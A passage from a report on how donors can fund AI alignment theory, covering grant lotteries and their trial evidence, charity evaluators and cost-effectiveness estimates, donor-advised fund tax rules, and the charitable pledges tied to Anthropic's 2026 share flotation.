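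Goldberg and colleagues prove a more general version of this. If a funder knows the probabilities that connect scores to quality, some non-random choice always does at least as well as any lottery. This is a problem for the Swiss method, which assumes such a model and then draws lots. The case for a lottery has to rest on something the model leaves out, such as bias in the scores, the time and effort that deliberation takes, or the funder's doubts about the model itself.

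In hits-based giving, the chance of funding the best proposal may matter more than the average value of funded proposals. If nearly all the value comes from one great success in each round, the draw from the top half loses 74% of what strict ranking would achieve, while the narrow lottery loses 6%. Rare successes make a broad lottery look worse, provided reviewers judge the best proposal as fairly as the others.

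Reviewers may mark down the best proposal because it is so unusual, and the last column shows what happens if they do. The penalty in the table is 1.4 standard deviations of the average score, about equal to the gap that Boudreau and colleagues estimated between the most and least novel proposals in their experiment. With this penalty, strict ranking funds the best proposal slightly less often than a random draw from all the proposals would. A random draw from the top half does best, though it still misses the best proposal six times out of seven.

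This is a harsh assumption, because it treats the whole gap between those two extremes as prejudice. With a penalty of one standard deviation, ranking picks the best proposal 23% of the time, and a random draw from the top half picks it 17% of the time. The draw does better only when the penalty exceeds about 1.2 standard deviations. A donor who believes reviewers are that prejudiced should probably look for different reviewers before trying a lottery.

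### Golden tickets and runners-up

A funder with money for a few more projects can draw lots, fund the next proposals in the ranking, or give each reviewer a golden ticket to rescue one proposal. Wang compared these three options in the study of rejected machine learning papers described earlier.

With room for 1% more papers, the runners-up finished 10.7 citation percentiles above papers drawn at random from all rejections. With room for 10% more, the advantage was 6.6 percentiles, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Ranking papers by their single highest score did almost as well, but apparently only because papers with one high score tend to have high averages too. Wang also compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept, and found no clear difference in citations.

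Funding the papers that reviewers disagreed about most did better than funding those with one unusual supporter, but it had no clear advantage over the lottery.

These results probably exaggerate the downside of a real funding lottery, because the draw included papers that a funder would have screened out. We also can't use them to judge the value of real golden tickets, because Wang had only reviewers' scores. The question matters to many applicants, since 22% of unfunded proposals in four sections of a Swiss funding call had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding boundary. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

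Until those trials have results, a donor who trusts a panel's scores should keep funding proposals in order of rank, and fund proposals further down the list when the donor has more money.

### What happened when funders tried it

The British trial provides the clearest evidence on who applies. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) covers grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Since 2022, the academy's fellows have checked each application against a quality threshold, and the academy has chosen at random among those that pass. About 60% pass in each round. Applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 in the latest reported round.

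In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy received over 1,200 applications and made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. If 60% of applications passed the threshold again, each of those had roughly a one in three chance in the draw.

The increase was probably not just part of a general trend. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes before and after the change. It found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The share of researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. Most of the change in awards therefore seems to come from the change in who applied.

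But interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* suggest that the draw also helped. Before the trial, non-white researchers sent in 25% of applications and won 19% of awards. After four rounds, they accounted for 35% of applications and 34% of awards.

The academy also wanted to reduce the burden on its assessors. Applications rose from 600 to 1,100, so assessors save time overall only if they spend more than about 45% less time on each one. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to see what the grants produced. There is good evidence that a lottery can attract new applicants, but not yet that it funds better or worse research.

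Austria's 1000 Ideas programme is closer to what a donor to alignment theory might want, because it funds unconventional basic research. It offers up to €175,000 for two years. Board members of the Austrian Science Fund screen anonymous proposals, an international jury decides which ones deserve funding, and the fund then makes some of the awards by lottery. About 7.5% of applicants succeed, compared with 23% in the fund's main programme for research projects.

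*Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF’s 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) found that citations to the funded researchers' work varied more than citations to work from the main programme. After the award, the winners' research also became more novel relative to that of unsuccessful applicants, as measured by how unusually it combined fields. Both results fit the programme's aims, but neither isolates the effect of the lottery, because the programme also differs from the main one in its anonymity, smaller grants and open invitation to take risks.

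The evaluation tries to isolate the lottery's effect. It reports that when chance was involved, an applicant's past citations mattered less to success and novelty mattered more. A draw would weaken the advantage of a strong record, but a fair draw can't favour the more novel proposals in it, so the link with novelty must come from which proposals the jury put into the draw, or from luck. Vingre and colleagues warn that few proposals reached the draw and treat the result as only indicative.

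About a fifth of the winners who replied to the survey said their original approach had failed. Vingre's later article, *Funding high-risk research*, puts the share at about a quarter. The survey reached 102 winners and 62% replied, so these shares represent roughly 13 to 16 people. Many of them said they had still learned something useful, such as a new method. Even a quarter is a low failure rate for a programme that invites applicants to have "the courage to fail", and far below the nine in ten from the earlier example of hits-based giving. Either the projects were less risky than they sounded or researchers are reluctant to call their own work a failure.

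The winners also reported €47.5 million in later funding, nearly three times the €16.3 million the programme cost. Some of them would probably have won other grants anyway.

From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation made a more direct comparison by running a jury and a lottery side by side in its "Experiment!" programme. According to the foundation, staff first shortlisted 80 to 120 applications, and the jury chose the best 15 to 20. All eligible applications, including the jury's choices, then entered the lottery. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* (Parr, Sarfraz and colleagues, 2026) reports no difference between the jury's projects and the lottery's in numbers of publications or patent applications.

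This is encouraging for lotteries, since the bell-curve model predicts a clear gap in merit between the two groups. But the number of papers is a poor measure of a daring project's merit, and the groups were probably too small to reveal a moderate difference.

### Learning from the losers

A lottery also creates a control group. Winners and losers in the same draw differ only by luck, so a funder that follows both can see what its money changed. Funders that don't use lotteries can rarely measure their counterfactual impact this well.

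Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, compared winners and losers among 88 researchers from the New Zealand draw, followed for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with a 95% credible interval from 0.67 to 1.39. The ratio for citations was 1.06, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.43. The results are compatible with a grant cutting a researcher's publications by a third or raising them by more than a third. Philip Clarke, a co-author, told HERC, an Oxford health economics centre involved in the study, that the results were inconclusive and that the study was valuable as a proof of concept.

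Everyone in the study had passed the same review and entered the same draw, so it compared people who received a grant with people who did not. It is not evidence that lotteries choose as well as panels.

New Zealand's applicants mostly accepted the method. In a survey by Liu, Choy and colleagues (*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, 2020), 25% thought a lottery was inappropriate for these small, exploratory grants. Fewer supported using it elsewhere, and winners liked it more than losers did.

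Kolarz (2026), in *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, considers the evidence strong enough for many more funders to adopt partial randomisation. That seems right for narrow draws, which have little downside even in theory. Broad draws are harder to justify because their theoretical downside is large and nobody has yet measured their long-term results.

### Would a lottery suit alignment theory?

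No AI safety funder appears to have published a trial of partial randomisation. Donor lotteries are different because they randomly choose who allocates the money, not which projects receive it.

Many donors to alignment theory see too few proposals for a lottery to help. A donor choosing two projects from five has already read all five, so a draw saves no time and ignores what the donor has learned. If the choice depends on which school of thought is right, the donor can give one grant to each school, while a lottery could result in both going to the same one.

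Interval methods are a poor fit for the same reason. Of the two invented proposals in the section on reviewer agreement, one split its reviewers into two camps and the other just had noisy scores, but both had scores from 2 to 8. If the donor used the lowest and highest scores as the interval, MERIT would treat the two proposals as tied. The donor would lose the most useful information in the reviews, which is that one disagreement had a reason behind it.

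With 101 shortlisted proposals and 60 grants, the Alignment Project was large enough to use a narrow lottery. It could have funded the best 40 outright, drawn 20 from the next 40 and rejected the other 21. UK AISI could then have compared the 20 winners of the draw with the 20 losers, and seen how many losers found money elsewhere. But with groups that small, a standard test would reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more in any outcome. Several funders would have to pool their draws to detect smaller differences.

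Harmful projects are a bigger problem. The calculations above treat a bad choice as a less valuable project, but some projects might do damage, for instance by helping developers build more capable systems. A draw gives such a project the same chance as any other that passes the threshold. Before the draw, reviewers should therefore be able to veto any proposal they consider dangerous, whatever its scientific score.

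Grantmakers in this field would also disagree about which proposals to veto. The Lightcone grantmaker who opposes funding interpretability would exclude much of what other funders consider central. A lottery can't settle that dispute, because somebody still has to decide which proposals may enter.

AI-written applications make the threshold for entering the draw even more important. Kolarz warns that AI tools make it easier to apply for grants, which adds to reviewers' workload. An equal draw gives every adequate proposal the same chance, so a person who submits five gets five chances. Suppose 40 sound proposals compete for ten grants, and 60 polished but empty ones also get past the reviewers. On average, the draw would fund four sound projects and six empty ones. A funder can limit each person to one application, but it also needs reviewers who can recognise an empty proposal, which in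 alignment theory requires the same scarce expertise that the lottery was supposed to save.

A funder can instead hold the lottery before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied a German scheme that did this. They estimated that it cost 68% less than ordinary peer review, counting everyone's time, and found that 23% more of the funded projects came from women than under an earlier procedure. Holding the lottery first also lets the funder fix the number of reviews in advance, however many people apply. Kolarz suggests that people could sign up first and write a proposal only if they win the draw.

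Grantmaking.ai's round had 581 applications for 33 grants. Under the bell-curve model, strict ranking with one reviewer per application would gain about 1.00 standard deviation in merit. Drawing 200 applicants at random and giving each three reviewers would take about the same number of reviews and gain about 1.06. It would also spare 381 people from writing a proposal if the programme held the draw before proposals were written. But the best applicant would win only about a third of the time, compared with nearly half if someone read every application once. A donor who wants many decent small projects might accept those odds, while one looking for a single breakthrough would do better to read everything.

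## Charity evaluators and cost-effectiveness estimates

Most donors don't have time to read 581 applications, or even the 200 that a lottery might leave. Donors in global health can rely on a charity evaluator such as GiveWell, and people in AI safety have asked for years why their field has no equivalent.

### How GiveWell reaches a recommendation

GiveWell chooses a programme before it chooses a charity. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* says the organisation looks for programmes that researchers have studied rigorously, ideally more than once. Most of these are health programmes, such as those that provide malaria nets or vitamin A supplements.

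It then models the programme's cost per outcome. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that malaria medicine in Borno, Nigeria, costs $6 per child and about $3,500 per life saved, which implies one life saved per roughly 580 children treated. In Togo, it costs $12 per child and $6,500 per life saved, or one life per 540 children. The two grants prevent about the same number of deaths per child treated, so nearly all of the difference in cost per life saved comes from the cost of delivery.

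These models have dozens of inputs. GiveWell has to judge, for example, whether a trial's results hold in another country, and how many children would get the treatment without its grant. It compares the final figure with a benchmark, the good done per dollar by giving cash to very poor people. GiveWell (2026) now funds programmes that it estimates do at least six times as much good as the benchmark. It lowered this threshold from eight times because it expects to have more money.

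GiveWell also asks what a charity would do with extra money. In its illustration, the first $1 million for nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves a life for every $8,000. A donor who gives after the first $1 million should use the $8,000 figure.

After making a grant, GiveWell checks monitoring data. For some grants, it publishes a "lookback" two to three years later that compares its forecasts with what happened.

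| GiveWell's step | Counterpart in alignment theory |
|---|---|
| Trials show that a programme works | None, because nobody can compare a world that has a theory with one that lacks it |
| A model gives the cost per outcome | The arithmetic carries over, but there are no data for the main inputs |
| Monitoring counts nets or treated children | Donors can count proofs and adopters, but nobody knows how these relate to the risk of catastrophe |
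| Researchers estimate room for more funding | Carries over almost unchanged |
| A lookback compares forecasts with results | Works for papers and uptake, but not for the reduction in risk |

Even with all this evidence, GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates "extremely rough" and warns donors not to take them literally. It recently raised its estimate for one well-known cash programme three- to fourfold because of new research.

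GiveWell requires its top charities to have a high likelihood of substantial impact, which is close to the opposite of hits-based giving. A small chance of an enormous impact does not qualify, so alignment theory would fail this test even if the research were excellent. GiveWell makes less certain grants from a separate fund, and it considers speculative, long-term work best suited to highly engaged donors.

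The rating site Charity Navigator combines 49 metrics on finance, impact, leadership, and pay and culture into a rating of up to four stars, which can help a donor spot a badly run charity. The impact metrics cover programme results, but they can't show whether a mathematical definition will help anyone build a safe AI. Charity Navigator also needs several years of tax filings, so it may list a new research group without rating it. It can't rate a theorist who works alone, because it rates only charities.

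### The same arithmetic for a theory grant

Suppose a donor pays the whole cost of a small theory agenda that nobody else would fund. A simple estimate of its value is:

chance the agenda succeeds × chance developers use it × reduction in risk ÷ cost

The reduction in risk is how much the probability of an AI catastrophe would fall if developers used the theory. The table gives invented but plausible values for each input. Its last row uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe.

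| Input | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the agenda succeeds | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Chance developers use it in time | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 10 percentage points | 100 |
| Cost | $5 million | $1 million | 5 |
| **Microdooms per $1 million** | **0.01** | **5,000** | **500,000** |

The answer spans between five and six orders of magnitude from the case where every input is at its worst to the case where every input is at its best. Both cases are unlikely, but if the inputs are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of answers still spans nearly three orders of magnitude.

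Under the same assumption, the median is about 7 microdooms per $1 million and the average about 45. The average is higher because most of it comes from a few very optimistic combinations of inputs. Hits-based donors care about the average, so their conclusion depends heavily on the most optimistic values they are willing to enter.

The estimate also can't show whether the grant is more cost-effective than a malaria charity. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the pessimistic figure comes to $12,500 per expected life saved and the optimistic one to 2.5 cents. GiveWell's top charities cost $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, which is within that range.

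Thomas Larsen tried a different calculation in the discussion under Eevee (2023), *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (Longtermist projects aim to improve the far future, often by preventing human extinction.) Larsen was then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants. He assumed that 3,000 person-years of research had solved 1% of the alignment problem, and that solving the whole problem was half of what a good outcome required. On those assumptions, an average person-year of research is worth about 1.7 microdooms (0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000). At $150,000 a year, that is about 11 microdooms per $1 million. This is close to the median above, but both figures rest on guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence.

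Larsen also estimated that a campaign for AI regulation was worth 400 microdooms, based on a 4% chance of passing a law that would cut the risk by one percentage point. He noted that a badly designed law might instead raise the risk by five points, which would make the campaign worth minus 2,000 microdooms. The table above does not include any harm that theory might do.

Larsen called both estimates terrible but thought ten hours of work on each could greatly reduce the uncertainty. That seems too optimistic for theoretical research. Ten hours might be enough to find a mistake in the reasoning, such as counting the same benefit twice, but not to establish a success rate for agendas that nobody has finished.

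Cost-effectiveness estimates are more useful for comparing similar projects. If two theory agendas would reduce risk by the same amount if they succeeded and were used, the donor can leave that amount out of the comparison. An agenda with a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of then being used is slightly better than an equally expensive one with chances of 1% and 40% (0.5% against 0.4%). The donor can ask experts about those four probabilities without first settling how dangerous AI is.

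A donor can also work backwards to find how likely an agenda must be to succeed to match another project. Suppose the other project offers 50 microdooms per $1 million. A $2 million theory agenda has a 20% chance of being used if it succeeds, and would then cut the risk by one percentage point. The agenda needs a 5% chance of success to match the other project. A reviewer may find it easier to judge whether success is more likely than that than to judge how good the agenda is.

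### Attempts at a GiveWell for AI safety

The longest-running attempt to evaluate AI safety organisations was by Larks, a pseudonymous donor who published a review every year from 2016 to 2021, comparing each organisation's research with its budget and checking its financial reserves. Larks summarised dozens of papers a year but did not estimate impact in numbers. The reviews gave Larks's choice of charity in code so that readers would form their own view first. In the last review, Larks found that many of the groups doing the best research were poor places to donate because they were companies, already had enough money or disclosed too little.

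Larks stopped writing the reviews because they had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and it was never clear how many people they helped, though some donors said they had benefited, sometimes years later. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later map of the field, covers similar ground, but directing donations is not its main purpose.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, tried to quantify the value of organisations' work to see how useful such evaluations would be. He did not arrive at estimates that could rank the organisations. To do so, he would have needed to put a number on each remaining uncertainty and then convert very different kinds of work into one unit. He also mostly left out the groups Larks covered, which included most of the alignment organisations.

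Sempere was unusually open about his mistakes. He counted two significant errors and about six minor ones in an earlier evaluation of 24 grants, and significant errors in at least three of his assessments of ten prize-winning forum posts. Donors should expect similar error rates from anyone who evaluates this much work quickly and alone.

In 2025 Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, spent about 20 hours on a trial described in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*. It listed 13 nonprofits trying to make AI systems themselves safe, with a focus on superintelligence. Many of them did theory, partly because experiments relevant to superintelligence need so much computing power that companies are better placed to run them. Six were publicly seeking donations, but the trial ended without ranking them. Often the only information available about a group was its own appeal and the fact that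 it hadn't found money elsewhere.

Manifund's next attempt did produce numbers, but for a much easier subject. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch chose online videos because the data were easiest to get. They multiplied the minutes people watched by three factors: the quality of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how far they themselves agreed with that message. Good channels provided 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality.

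The quality factors are largely subjective. Chen and Abramovitch suggest normal values from 0.1 to 100 for the audience and from 0.01 to 10 for the message's fidelity, so these two factors alone can change a score a millionfold. The agreement factor can make the score negative.

One creator also disputed the data, replying that his score should be 389, not 18, because the analysis had undercounted his viewing minutes by an order of magnitude and listed his cost as $24,000 instead of $8,000. He had pointed out problems with the draft and suggested delaying publication. Alignment theory is harder to measure than public view counts, so its evaluators should let researchers check a draft.

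### The debate over why no evaluator exists

In September 2025, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for estimates of how much a $10 million donation would reduce extinction risk. The researcher Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce them with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. He said a rough estimate would need made-up inputs that readers would disagree about, and changing those inputs would radically change the answer. He still thought people in AI safety should put numbers on their beliefs more often.

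Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and had earlier worked at GiveWell, thought the estimates would go out of date too quickly. A line of research can come in and out of fashion in a few years, whereas one of the studies GiveWell relies on took about eight years. She also doubted that enough small and medium-sized donors would use the results. That objection is weaker now that new donors, including Anthropic's co-founders, are arriving.

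Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, said that good evaluators are rare and that criticising people publicly in such a close-knit field takes thick skin. He added that large funders can show their analyses to their own donors privately, so publishing them brings more risk than reward. His own experience supports some of this, since he said in April 2026 that Manifund had no further evaluations planned after the one on videos.

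In the 2023 discussion, Eevee suggested avoiding the big disagreements by rating only things like research quality and workplace culture. Another participant asked how many subfields have an agreed standard for research quality. Alignment theory has no such standard, so rating its research quality would bring back the disagreements.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed stating the disagreement openly. An evaluator would describe a worldview and then estimate what an extra $1 million would achieve if that worldview were true. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate this for the question of whether today's safety methods will still work on far more capable systems.

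| Microdooms per $1 million | If today's methods carry over | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 1 | 50 |
| Model evaluations | 20 | 2 |

With these numbers, a donor should prefer theory unless they are more than 72% confident that today's methods will carry over. A single score for each project would hide this threshold. Two donors who disagree about AI could use the same table and reasonably choose different projects.

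The results still depend on guesses within each worldview. If the 50 should be 20, the threshold falls from 72% to 49%. An evaluator also has to choose which worldviews to include, and probably can't cover more than a few. But this approach suits a preparadigmatic field better than a single ranking.

### Advisers and databases

Longview Philanthropy offers private advice to donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. It uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its methods differ from GiveWell's. Smaller donors can give to its Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which promotes effective giving and evaluates charity evaluators, lists the fund as recommended in *Longview Philanthropy*.

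*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) explains the reasoning behind that recommendation. Townsend saw partial or full reasoning for six of Longview's past grants or investigations, and some private material on the fund's grants. Longview's network of advisers and its habit of writing down the case against a grant impressed him. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two highly qualified experts. Townsend could follow the argument but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises. The recipient of an older grant, whose results he could check, had met or exceeded Longview's forecasts.

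Longview had no standard measure of a grant's benefit and no fixed bar for funding. It ranked its options informally and funded the best. Townsend accepted this approach because Longview made relatively few grants. Longview also checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant, so it could easily miss a pattern of overoptimism.

This was a limited test. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each evaluator, and much of that went on planning and communication. Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can had also started Longview's fund, written its public reports and belonged to the same legal entity as the fund. He could not tell whether the next dollar would do more good at Longview's fund or at the Long-Term Future Fund, so Giving What We Can recommended both and split its own money equally. It had not re-evaluated either fund since 2023 when it published *GWWC's 2025 evaluations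 of evaluators*, which listed both among its next priorities.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, publishes its reasons for individual grants. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five of its grants, worth just over $1.16 million in total. About two-thirds of the money went to model evaluations and the rest to AI governance, with nothing for alignment theory. Two of the grants paid for tests of whether AI systems manipulate people, which the EU's AI Office needed before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. These are sensible grants with a known user and a deadline, which theorists can rarely offer.

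Grantmaking.ai collects information so that donors can judge projects for themselves. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database where organisations and individual researchers keep profiles listing their funding needs, how much money they have left and their applications to other funders. Experienced reviewers publish their favourite projects and explain their choices, and anyone can comment. The database is mainly for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more who lack inside contacts.

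The $1 million round was a first test of the platform, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 that large funders find too small to assess efficiently. Most of each application was public, and winners agreed to publish brief updates every quarter, so the database could make it much easier to review later how the grants turned out.

The builders acknowledge that applicants may try to game the platform, that popular projects may crowd out better ones and that public criticism can hurt people. They considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others but decided against it for the first round. That was probably a mistake, since reviewers who see earlier scores may be influenced by them.

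### Ratings and work that is easy to explain

A public evaluator could correct mistakes that private funders have little reason to admit. If donors knew why Coefficient had rejected a project, for example, they could decide whether they agreed.

But public evaluators tend to favour work that outsiders can understand. Longview's fund requires its grants to be understandable to donors, and Townsend acknowledges that this may exclude valuable projects that are hard to explain. Chen and Abramovitch started with videos because they could count views. If donors gave large sums based on such ratings, theorists would have a reason to choose problems with quick, visible results. A promising definition that takes five years to develop would look like a failure throughout that time.

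Publishing can also make the reasoning behind a grant look more certain than it was. Townsend found that Longview's internal notes usually covered a grant's possible downsides, but Giving What We Can left them out when it wrote the public reports.

An evaluator of alignment theory should therefore publish the material behind a judgment and leave out the star rating. A page on each project would help donors if it gave the project's funding gap, other funders' reasons for declining, the best case against it, and a cost-effectiveness estimate under each of two or three worldviews. Larks's experience suggests that someone would have to pay for this work, because a volunteer is unlikely to keep it up for long.

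## Donor-advised funds, pooled funds and donor lotteries

A donor may have to give before knowing which projects to support, for example because a company has just gone public and the tax year is about to end. Another may want to support alignment theory but have no time to read even one evaluation. Donor-advised funds, pooled funds and donor lotteries help by changing who chooses the projects and when. Someone still has to tell good theory from bad, and these arrangements don't make that any easier.

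### From gift to grant

A US donor can put cash or shares into a donor-advised fund. The charity that runs the account, called the sponsor, can invest the money until the donor recommends a grant.

A gift to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable. Under the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the federal tax law on these accounts, the sponsor owns and controls the fund, and the donor has only "advisory privileges". Sponsors normally follow the donor's advice, but they don't have to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *donor advised funds* describes a lawsuit alleging that a sponsor cut off access to an account and refused to make specific grants. Experts call the case highly unusual.

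The tax advantage is greatest for shares that have risen in value, and the American Heart Association's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2026) tells financial advisers to encourage such gifts. Suppose an engineer has held shares for several years that cost $50,000 and are now worth $1 million. Selling them could mean federal tax of 23.8% on the gain, or about $226,000, leaving $774,000 to give. If the engineer gives the shares instead, the sponsor can sell them without paying that tax and use the whole $1 million for grants. The engineer can also deduct $1 million from taxable income, which since 2026 saves at most 35 cents per dollar, or $350,000. The gift therefore costs the engineer about $424,000 compared with selling the shares and keeping the money.

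This is close to the best case. Donors can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30% of their income each year, though they can carry the rest forward for five years. Staff who owed income tax on their shares when they received them have a smaller gain, so donating the shares saves them less capital gains tax. The very richest donors can save even more. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts the public subsidy at up to 73 cents per dollar given, and objects that the biggest donors prefer to fund intermediaries rather than charities directly.

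Donor-advised funds have no annual payout rule. Private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the largest only just exceed this. Donor-advised funds pay out much more on average. *The annual DAF report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025), as quoted by TaxProf Blog, found that in the 2024 fiscal year US donors put $89.6 billion into these accounts, sponsors granted $64.9 billion from them, and assets rose by 27.5% to $326 billion.

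The reported payout rate was 25.3%, which appears to be the year's grants ($64.9 billion) divided by assets at the start of the year (about $256 billion). The rate was about 20% of assets at the end of the year. Neither rate shows how much a typical account pays out, because the average could be 25% even if accounts holding half the money paid out 50% and the rest paid out nothing. Sponsors can also make grants to other donor-advised funds, so some of the $64.9 billion may not have reached a working charity.

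Delay can be especially harmful in alignment theory. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will advance too far for new theory to help. A grant made a year from now would have to do 25% more good than the same grant today to have the same expected value (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Investment returns and better information about projects could supply some of that increase. But a donor who is not looking for better projects is probably losing value by waiting.

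### Paying a theorist who has no employer

Section 4966 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes the sponsor of a donor-advised fund 20% of any grant the fund makes to a "natural person". A manager who knowingly agrees to the grant owes another 5%, up to $10,000. A $100,000 grant to an independent theorist would therefore cost the sponsor $20,000 and the manager $5,000, so sponsors have little reason to make one.

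The tax on grants from donor-advised funds to individuals makes alignment theory harder to fund, because some good researchers have no institution, as was the case for Abram Demski after he left MIRI in 2024. A donor could have written him a personal cheque, without a tax deduction, but a direct grant from a donor-advised fund would have triggered the tax.

The tax does not apply to grants to most public charities, including universities and many research nonprofits, and this makes fiscal sponsorship possible. A public charity hosts the theorist's project, receives the grant, and then pays the theorist a salary or makes a grant of its own. Hosts commonly keep a fee of 5% to 10%, so a $100,000 grant might leave $90,000 to $95,000 for the research.

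This is lawful only if the host really controls the money. The host must decide that the project serves its own charitable purpose, check how the theorist spends the money, and be free to refuse. If it simply forwards money the donor has earmarked for one person, the tax authorities may treat the payment as a grant to that person. A donor should ask early which charity will host the project, because a theorist without a host may need time to find one.

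Two other exceptions involve more work. A sponsor can fund an organisation that is not a public charity, such as a small research company, if the purpose is charitable and the sponsor exercises "expenditure responsibility", which means checking the recipient beforehand and getting reports on how it spent the money. A fund can also pay individuals for travel, study and similar purposes if the sponsor appoints every member of the selection committee, the donor and related people do not control the committee, and the sponsor's board approves an objective procedure in advance. A group of donors could support doctoral students in alignment theory this way, but it would be a lot of work for one grant.

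Donors can't use donor-advised funds for private gain. If a grant gives the donor or a close relative more than an incidental benefit, section 4967 taxes that benefit at 125%. A donor who wants to pay for a spouse's research needs to use other money.

### The Anthropic flotation

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The company, its staff and its founders have all promised large gifts of stock, but the promises differ in how firm they are and when the money might arrive. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms.

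The table values each promise at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November.

| Source of the gift | Approximate value | Earliest timing | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced | Anthropic has already contributed 846.8 million shares |
| Shares pledged by employees | $21 billion | For most, spring 2027 | Pledged through a company programme; outside estimate of the amount |
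| Anthropic's match on those shares | $49 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts | Depends on the estimate above |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | Some shares around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Voluntary and revocable |

The employee and match figures are TechCrunch's estimates at $95 a share, rescaled to the later price. The founders' figure is rescaled from the Associated Press's estimate of $112 billion at $83 a share. Headline figures of $144 billion or $156 billion exclude the founders.

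Anthropic matches each share pledged by longer-serving employees with three more, and each share pledged by newer employees with one. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, which would mean that about 65% of the pledged value comes from people on the 3-to-1 terms. On those terms, an employee's $100,000 gift of shares results in $400,000 in total donations, which is a far bigger incentive than the tax deduction.

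*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the match in Class N stock and works with donor-advised fund sponsors such as Daffy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Class N shares carry almost no voting rights and generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A charity can therefore sell them like other stock, subject to any lock-up. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) points out that existing shareholders pay for the match.

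Most holders of Anthropic stock can't sell during a lock-up of up to 180 days, which could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares until spring. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, though part of their stock may become available at around 180. If the shares then go into donor-advised funds, there is no legal deadline for granting the money to charities.

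The founders' pledge is the largest and least certain promise. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the filing leaves the timing and recipients open and lists charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds as possible routes. Its estimate uses an earlier private share price and is about $33 billion lower than the value of the same shares at the flotation price. A founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast.

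Little of this money may reach alignment theory. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep much of its safety research in-house. The one use Anthropic has mentioned for the fund is work on AI's effect on jobs. Employees look like a more promising source of funding for outside theorists, but groups working on global health and animal welfare also hope for their support.

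If a tenth of the employees' shares and matches went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $700 million a year, compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. Nobody knows whether a tenth is a good guess. The amount also depends on the share price. Between the first day of trading and the following Monday, the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell by $12 billion. Research groups should not count on money from shares that nobody has sold yet when they decide whether to hire.

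### When AI shares pay for research on AI risk

Suppose a theorist shows that a popular way of training AI can't give the safety guarantees its developers want. If regulators took the result seriously, it could lower the value of the shares that paid for the work. A donor who owns such shares has a conflict of interest even if they want to know the truth.

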